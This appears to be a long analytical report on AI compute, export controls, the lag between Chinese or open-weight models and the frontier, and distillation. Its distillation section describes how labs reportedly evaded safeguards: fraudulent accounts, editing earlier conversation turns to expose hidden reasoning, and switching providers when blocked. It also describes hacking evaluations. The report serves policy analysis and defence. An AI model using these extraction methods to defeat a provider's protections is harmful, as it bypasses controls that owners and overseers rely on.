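Estimates of the share of China's AI compute that is rented overseas are reasonably close. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts it at about a fifth, rising to a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. An analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* says it is roughly 30 per cent of Chinese firms' AI compute. The think tank Institute for Progress estimated 24 per cent in October, with smuggled chips supplying another 22 per cent, according to 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*.

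The six months in ChinaTalk's title refers to how much later Chinese companies will have a given amount of compute. The Institute for Progress's projections imply a similar delay. Before the rule, the institute expected China's compute to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If the rule eliminated all the rented chips, China would end 2027 with 6 million, reaching that amount about seven months later than on the earlier trend.

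The delay in capability would be shorter, because methods improve in the meantime. With *g* = 3, the lag formula reduces those seven months to fewer than three. ChinaTalk also expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in compute. The immediate loss for China as a whole is therefore modest. The rule would matter more if it also slowed the annual growth of China's compute, because the lag would then lengthen with each new model.

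Individual companies could suffer much more. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published in The Business Times, cites people familiar with two of them. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights. One of these people blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas suppliers. If it loses all its overseas compute, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to around the middle of 2027.

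These reports are suggestive but not conclusive. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off, which may never happen. The rule was also only days old when Z.ai missed its date, so it can't explain much of that delay. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is true, better methods have made up for some of the missing compute, but the company has an interest in saying so.

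Evidence from before the rule better shows that a shortage of compute was already holding Chinese developers back. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba say in *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, that research slowed repeatedly over the previous year, partly because computing capacity was short. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July. DeepSeek began limiting the documents its chatbot would read in mid-November, to free chips for training.

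Whether the rule works will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk notes that one company, probably TikTok's owner ByteDance, provides 69 per cent of the revenue of the operator of the two largest data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the known rented capacity. ByteDance runs one of the world's biggest recommender systems, so a generous reading of the exemption could exempt much of that compute. Chinese companies are also looking for capacity in Europe and the United States. The Bureau's authority is open to challenge too, because it had previously advised that providing computing capacity did not fall under the export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Suppliers have nonetheless reacted to the rule. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's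 AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report of unused capacity in Asian data centres.

### Chips made in China

If China loses access to foreign chips, it will have to rely mainly on Huawei, which makes the country's most powerful AI chips. Huawei planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, each much less powerful than Nvidia's best. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei's output for the year is equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The main obstacle is manufacturing, because export controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips.

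DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). It has since tried again with its next flagship, V5. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at the level of leading Western developers.

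The Institute for Progress estimated that with no chip exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute from chips made in 2026 as China. If the leading American company had the same advantage over the leading Chinese company, and the Chinese company's compute doubled every year with *g* at 3, the formula gives a lag of 20 to 26 months. This estimate is crude and ignores the Nvidia chips that China already has, but it suggests that near-perfect controls might produce a lag of about two years. That is longer than the months that people who make the anyway argument tend to assume, but far shorter than the decades that would make the ability premise false.

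The controls could also be relaxed or become less effective. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that cutting China off pushes it to build a chip industry that Washington can't restrain. Supporters answer that Beijing had already chosen self-sufficiency and would pursue it either way. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is much less sure about later years.

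## How far behind followers have been

By the lag formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be six months to two years behind. Test scores show how long followers have actually taken. Most studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, partly because anyone can run and test an open-weight model. These comparisons also bear on the national version of the argument, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Most recent estimates of the lag are between two and ten months, depending on the tests and how the testers calculate it.

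### Looking back and looking forward

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes by combining the results of many tests. Open-weight models passed that score eight and a half months later, on 20 April 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6.

The same scores give a shorter lag of five months if we count back from Kimi K2.6's release in April 2026 to the last time the best closed models were no better. Those models stayed close to GPT-5's level until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5.

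The backward-looking gap is five months, measured as the time since the leaders were last at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's best, is eight and a half months. The ability premise concerns the forward-looking gap, since it is about how soon others could build what the leader has now. But nobody can measure that gap for today's best model until a follower has matched it, so most published figures are for the backward-looking gap.

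Finding the forward-looking gap for a current model requires a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) made one for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave to only a few outside organisations. The blogger estimated the model's ECI score at 161 and, by extending the trend of the best Chinese models, projected that they would reach that score in March 2027. That gives a forward-looking gap of 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14. The backward-looking gap at the time, for Moonshot's Kimi K3, was about five months.

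A Chinese company may have caught up sooner than forecast. In early November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on an index other than the ECI, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of work by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. Fable 5.1 is the successor to Fable 5, whose ECI score is about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3.1 Pro does as well on the ECI, Moonshot reached Mythos Preview's level in seven months rather than the forecast 11.

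### What the general indexes show

An index such as the ECI has to compare models that took different tests. It does so with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had answered different questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre for AI, uses a simple form of it in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

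*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

Here *p* is the chance that a model solves a task, *θ* is the model's capability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the results. A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI then rescales the values so that 400 more points of capability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 91 per cent. The ECI also estimates how sharply each test separates stronger models from weaker ones.

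Followers took longer to catch up when few companies trained large language models. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta took two years to offer researchers a model built to match it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and DeepSeek matched it about 14 months later.

Epoch AI found that from January 2023 to October 2025, open-weight models took an average of three to three and a half months to reach closed models' scores, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap closed for a while in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 scored about as well as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From January to May 2026 the average was four months. This isn't good evidence that the gap is widening, because Epoch AI averaged over levels of capability in the earlier study and over calendar days in the later one.

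Both averages depend on a generous rule about ties. To allow for noise, Epoch AI redraws its test results at random many times and recalculates every score. In the 2026 study, an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the redraws, so a model that is probably somewhat worse can count as equal. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the four-month average rose to six months.

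Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. This is longer than the lag for open-weight models, partly because Llama, which is American, shortens the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule for ties in the Chinese comparison, counting two models as equal only if their scores were within one point. At the time of the estimate, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026.

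Other counts look only at the day a follower releases a model, which makes the lag look shorter. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, Fable 5.1 was 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's daily average includes these waits between releases, but Raschka's figure for each model does not. Most of the lags he found were two to six months, including 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. yaroslavvb used a similar method in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and found that open-weight models that set a new record were 2.2 to 9.8 months behind. Both counts use versions of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

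Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, measured the gap differently, by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Using measurements by the research nonprofit METR, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models reach a given task length 4.4 months after closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's. Mozilla's earlier comparison of average test scores, described in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, found that closed models' lead fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then grew to 3.3 points.

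Most people can't run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving it. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less, according to its list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

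### Tests of hacking

General indexes give little information about specific dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking directly. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

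AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

The other kind was a simulated attack on a company network. In the main simulation, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulations than short tasks and can't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track during a long task. The simulated networks also have no defenders. AISI also warns that its results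 don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and got nearly the same result as AISI did with its short tasks, judging the model similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Across all subjects, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In October, Epoch AI's index of hacking ability put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. These tests differ too much to show whether the narrowing AISI reported has continued.

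The table lists the main measurements. It includes an average over 18 benchmarks from Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post.

| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI, open-weight and closed | Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3 to 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, ECI, open-weight and closed | Jan to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 without ties |
| Epoch AI, ECI, Chinese and American | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
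| scaling01, Kimi K3 on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index, record-setting models | to June 2026 | 2.2 to 9.8 months, latest 3.4 |
| Raschka in Head Topics, fixed version of that index | May 2024 to Dec 2026 | mostly 2 to 6 months, latest 64 days at release |
| Mozilla in Tom's Hardware, length of task | Sept 2026 | 4.4 months |
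| Doubleword, 18 benchmarks | undated | just under 5 months on average |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | models of Jan to Sept 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, all subjects | July 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, hacking | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | Sept 2026 | about 7 months |
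| Epoch AI, hacking index | Oct 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, frontier performance on a consumer graphics card | Aug 2025 | a year or less |

### Why the figures disagree

GLM-5.2's lag ranges from 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index to almost seven months on the simulated attack. It is four months on short hacking tasks and six on CAISI's full set. Z.ai claimed a smaller lag, placing the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old when GLM-5.2 came out, and Claude Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old.

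CAISI checked that claim with PortBench, an unpublished test it wrote itself. A model has to rewrite a working program in a different programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 36 points on PortBench but by only 6, 81 per cent to 75, on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test of repairing software.

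In 2026, open-weight models trailed the leaders by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than the leaders do, or fail to keep the answers out of their training data. Some of this tuning happens through the training environments that developers buy. According to Interconnects AI, Lambert's newsletter, the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers buy them later at a steep discount.

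Private tests could exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the private tests. Some tests are also too easy to show much of a gap. On three mathematics contests in CAISI's set, GLM-5.2 and the best closed models all scored at least 95 per cent.

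The measured lag also depends on which subjects are tested. Doubleword found that the average lag over its 18 benchmarks had stayed flat, but the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two while most others had grown moderately. An index weighted heavily towards coding will therefore show followers catching up. Short coding problems and tasks for agents make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, which helps explain why Kimi K3 looks six weeks behind on that index and five months behind on the ECI. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, adds that Kimi K3 ranked only tenth on an index of practical work for agents. Interconnects AI expects coding to remain the subject where open-weight models lag least, because so much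 code is public and a computer can check the answers.

Leading companies also hold models back, so a lag measured from their public releases starts too late. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 in June, three and a half months later. Followers delay too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for the end of the month, and RedMonk finds that such waits are growing. The time between a leader's public release and a follower's release of weights therefore shows how far apart outsiders get the two models, which can be well after the companies themselves have the capability.

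The followers' models cost less to run. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens in its simulated attack. At list prices, a full run would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. That would narrow the gap wherever repeated attempts eventually succeed, but it wouldn't help with a step the model can never complete. AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed.

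Public scores, ties and unreleased models tend to make followers look closer than they are. Six to ten months is therefore a better estimate of the lag in general capability than the popular figure of four months. The evidence on hacking is more direct and suggests a lag of about six months, at least for abilities that the leaders had reached by early 2026.

### What the lags say about the ability premise

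In the company version of the argument, the nearest rival is usually another American company, and the gap is far smaller than any in the table. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model on 5 February 2026, and Google followed two weeks later. The three models score between 155.3 and 156.6 on the ECI, a difference well within its margin of error. Meta reached 155.1 in April. If any one of these companies had not built a model that winter, the others could still have built an equally capable system at nearly the same time, which fits Amodei's phrase "nearly as fast".

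In the national version, the half-year lag gives defenders time to repair software with the leaders' models before anyone can download similar ones, but it doesn't keep a dangerous ability out of reach for long. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on Firefox, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The ability premise therefore holds for the abilities that companies have released so far. It is reasonable to extrapolate the premise to later, more dangerous ones as long as followers keep getting chips.

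The measured lags are also shorter than compute alone can easily explain. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and increases it fivefold a year. By the lag formula, a seven-month lag then requires methods to improve about tenfold a year, which is within the range of published estimates. A four-month lag requires them to improve 200-fold a year, far above even the range of 16 to 60. Generous scoring and help from the leaders are the obvious candidates to explain the difference.

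None of these series measures how long a follower would have taken without a leader. If Birch matches Ash's system seven months after its release, the dates are the same whether Birch was already building its own or started only after seeing Ash's. But in the second case, Birch might have needed years longer without Ash, and the measured lag would then greatly understate *d*, the delay that Ash could have caused by staying out.

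## How much leaders help those who follow

Whether the independence premise holds depends partly on how much longer Birch would need without Ash's help. Followers learn from leaders by seeing which methods work, training on the leaders' outputs and using published weights, as well as through theft and staff who change jobs.

### Knowing that a method works

A laboratory with a dozen unproven ideas has to divide its compute among them. Once a rival succeeds with one, the laboratory knows where to concentrate. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon broke after Roger Bannister first did in 1954.

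When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein-prediction contest in late 2020, outsiders learned only the outline of its design, a single network that compared related proteins and then worked out the molecule's shape in space. DeepMind published the detailed architecture and training methods on 15 July 2021. On the same day an academic team published its own program, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 per cent on the contest's proteins, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train. So a small team achieved most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months, knowing little more than the outline of the design and that it worked. But the team's laboratory had worked on proteins for decades, and it might have made much of this progress later without DeepMind.

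It is just as hard to tell how much OpenAI's o1 helped other developers build the reasoning models that followed it. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but OpenAI hid that chain from users. DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, four months later. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

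If the rumour is true, Anthropic must have had most of the parts ready. Cloutier and colleagues note that by the middle of 2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. So several companies would probably have built reasoning models without o1, though perhaps months later, because none had yet committed to a large public release.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

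Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Suppose Birch wants its model to repair software as well as Ash's does. A simple version has four steps:

1. Birch collects several hundred thousand programming problems.
2. It sends them to Ash's model and saves the answers, with as much of the reasoning as it can get.
3. It runs the repaired programs and discards the answers that fail.
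4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

The last step works like pre-training, but on much better text. For a problem *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training lowers

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote, and the sum runs over all *n* tokens. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

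In the original form of distillation, described by Google researchers in 2015, the student model learns to match the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word a 60 per cent chance and another 30, the student learns both numbers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies selling access to a closed model don't reveal enough for this. Their rivals have to train on the finished text, which carries less information per token.

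DeepSeek's experiment with R1 suggests roughly how much ability carries over to smaller models. The company trained smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. AIME, like MATH, is a set of competition problems.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
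| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, it does only slightly better than guessing. Small models have trouble storing broad knowledge, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size kept the same range of abilities.

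Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not ten. The estimate is based on cases that are only loosely comparable. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The mini models do worse on questions that require recalling many facts.

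Even a threefold saving would reduce a tenfold compute gap to 3.3-fold. With methods improving threefold a year and the follower's compute growing fivefold, the lag formula gives about five months instead of ten. Five months is close to the lag testers have measured, so distillation could plausibly explain why followers are closer to the leaders than expected from their compute.

Distillation can't replace a follower's own reinforcement learning. Interconnects points out that generating the student model's attempts takes most of the compute in this kind of training, and that another model's attempts can't be used instead. Researchers have also often found that training on a particular teacher's answers made the student worse.

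### What the leading companies allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of covertly training on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions.

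The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

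Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a shell company to resell access to Claude and collect such transcripts. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using a Chinese model received Claude's answers. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI attributed some of the attempts to copy its own models to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

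None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed reported the story. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories, which it doesn't name, dispute that distillation explains their rapid progress. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms, but outsiders can inspect little of this.

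The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a follower learned. Responding in Interconnects to the February accusations, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's post-training sets. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model, though he considered DeepSeek's share negligible. Overall, he doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag. But he wrote before Anthropic reported the far larger totals. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as he assumed the earlier ones were, they came to at least 1.5 trillion tokens.

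Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments and study model architectures, and that Z.ai used it to write problems and filter training data. A follower can use a teacher model to build the problems and graders that reinforcement learning needs, though the teacher's answers can't replace the reinforcement learning itself.

Anthropic argues that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It has an interest in saying so, because it competes with these companies and uses the claim to defend chip controls. If the claim is true, it counts against the independence premise in the national version of the argument, because the less careful rivals are advancing faster partly by training on answers the careful developer sells. The safeguards don't transfer with the abilities. In Anthropic's research,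 distillation helped models acquire dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the training answers contained little about either subject.

### Whether leaders can close this route

Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on hiding their models' reasoning, which is more useful for training a student model than the final answer alone. Anthropic returns this reasoning to customers in encrypted form. Since 31 August 2026, it has stopped new accounts on several of its models from changing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* extends the rule to all accounts that connect their own software to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and has trained programs called classifiers to recognise and block attempts to extract reasoning.

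According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that adapted to each refusal. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that these attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

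These are the companies' own measurements. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that Anthropic's figure covers only its own platform, so the distillers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic says Z.ai did this before the release of GLM-5.3. When Fable's safeguards blocked its attempts to copy hacking skills, Z.ai turned to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers.

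Followers can also learn without the hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive security. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw the summaries that ordinary users get. The copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training. But OKdiario reports that after further training it stayed ahead only when it could use the most compute OpenAI tested, and did worse with less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking ability. But the result suggests that hiding 99 per cent of the reasoning removes a much smaller share of the help.

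There are some early signs that these defences affect followers. One person blamed the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 partly on them. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with them too, and suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. But the United States tightened its chip rules in the same autumn, so if the lag did grow, we couldn't tell which measure had caused it.

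A leader can go further and withhold the model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Withholding a model stops rivals from training on its answers, but they still learn what is possible if the leader announces the results. The leader also gives up the revenue and influence that Anthropic gives as reasons for being at the frontier. Interconnects predicts that no leading company will stop selling access soon.

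### When developers publish their weights

Followers can learn from an open-weight model without using fraudulent accounts. They can train it further, or collect as many answers as their chips can produce, along with the full probabilities that companies withhold for closed models. Researchers in the United States and China did much of their work on Meta's Llama models when those were the best available, and later moved to Alibaba's Qwen. Lambert thinks that because Chinese companies build on each other's published work, breakthroughs spread faster among them than through private conversations in Silicon Valley.

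Developers have repeatedly changed their policies on releasing weights. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open release. Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning its largest open-weight model, Llama 4 Behemoth, for a closed one. By April 2026 it reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed and "eventually" offer open versions. Alibaba has released most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, and its larger Qwen 4 is available only through its own service. Baidu had defended closed models but later released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

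A careful developer that keeps its weights closed adds nothing directly to this shared stock, and its staying out of the race wouldn't shrink the stock much. But the two kinds of help can combine. If Alibaba uses Claude's answers to improve an open Qwen model, anyone who downloads the model gets some of the benefit without contacting Anthropic.

### The lag if nobody had led

Let *L* be the measured lag between Ash and Birch, and let *h* be the extra time Birch would need without Ash's help. Let *c* be the time until another leading company, Cedar, reaches the same capability. If Ash stays out, its absence delays the dangerous system by

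*d* = the smaller of *c* and *L* + *h*.

Suppose *L* is seven months. If Birch would lose only the benefit of distillation, *h* might be about five months, by the rough calculation above, so Birch would arrive after about a year. If Birch had also relied on Ash to show that the approach worked, *h* could be years.

Both growth rates in the lag formula depend partly on the leaders, who invent many of the methods that make training cheaper and whose sales persuade investors to pay for rivals' chips. If methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fivefold, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute needs ten months to reach what the leader would have built. If both only double each year, the developer needs 20 months. If methods improve by half each year and compute doesn't grow, it needs more than five and a half years. Nobody knows which of these is closest to a world in which the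 leaders had stopped, and the formula doesn't allow for an idea that only the leaders would have found.

The best evidence would be followers' dated internal records, showing which projects they had started and how much compute they had assigned before a leader's announcement. Companies don't publish these. The new defences against distillation may offer a partial test. If a follower's lag grows while its supply of chips stays the same, that would suggest distillation had been helping it. But this would test only the effect of distillation, because followers would still see every new product the leaders launched.

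The period between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 eighteen months later provides weak evidence that followers rely on leaders. By Cloutier and colleagues' account, the frontier rose little in that time because OpenAI was mostly making its models cheaper and faster. Open-weight developers closed much of the gap, but none of them moved ahead with a new kind of model. This fits the idea that followers mainly pursue targets that leaders have already reached, but they also had less compute and less experience, so they may simply have been unable to go further.

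People who think followers would manage alone can point out that independent discovery is common. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, and scientists who share the same earlier results and tools often reach the next step at about the same time. AI researchers share published papers, similar chips and the scaling laws, and in 2024 many of them were already working on the idea behind o1. The next improvement to a known method is therefore unlikely to take decades longer without the leader. The argument is weaker for improvements that depend on very expensive experiments, because fewer groups can run them.

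The stronger objection concerns *c*. If Cedar would reach the capability two months after Ash, then *d* is at most two months, however long Birch would have needed alone. Birch could watch Cedar's product launches and train on Cedar's answers instead. In early 2026, the leading American companies were so close that if any one of them had stopped, followers could still have learned from the others. The help that leaders give therefore does little to weaken the independence premise when one company decides alone. It matters much more if the leading companies stop together, because followers would then lose the leaders' help as well as their competition.

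## Whether others would go ahead if the leaders stopped

At least a few companies could match the leaders' systems within months. The independence premise also requires that they would choose to go ahead alone, and to do that they would need investors who will pay for the work and a government that allows it.

### The case that it will happen anyway

People who think technology arrives regardless of what any one group does often point to simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and in 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. But a list of inventions leaves out everything nobody built, so it can't show how often people decline to build something.

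The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture includes no timeline, so it supports only the claim that someone will build dangerous AI eventually. Bostrom recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would be pointless if nobody could affect the timing.

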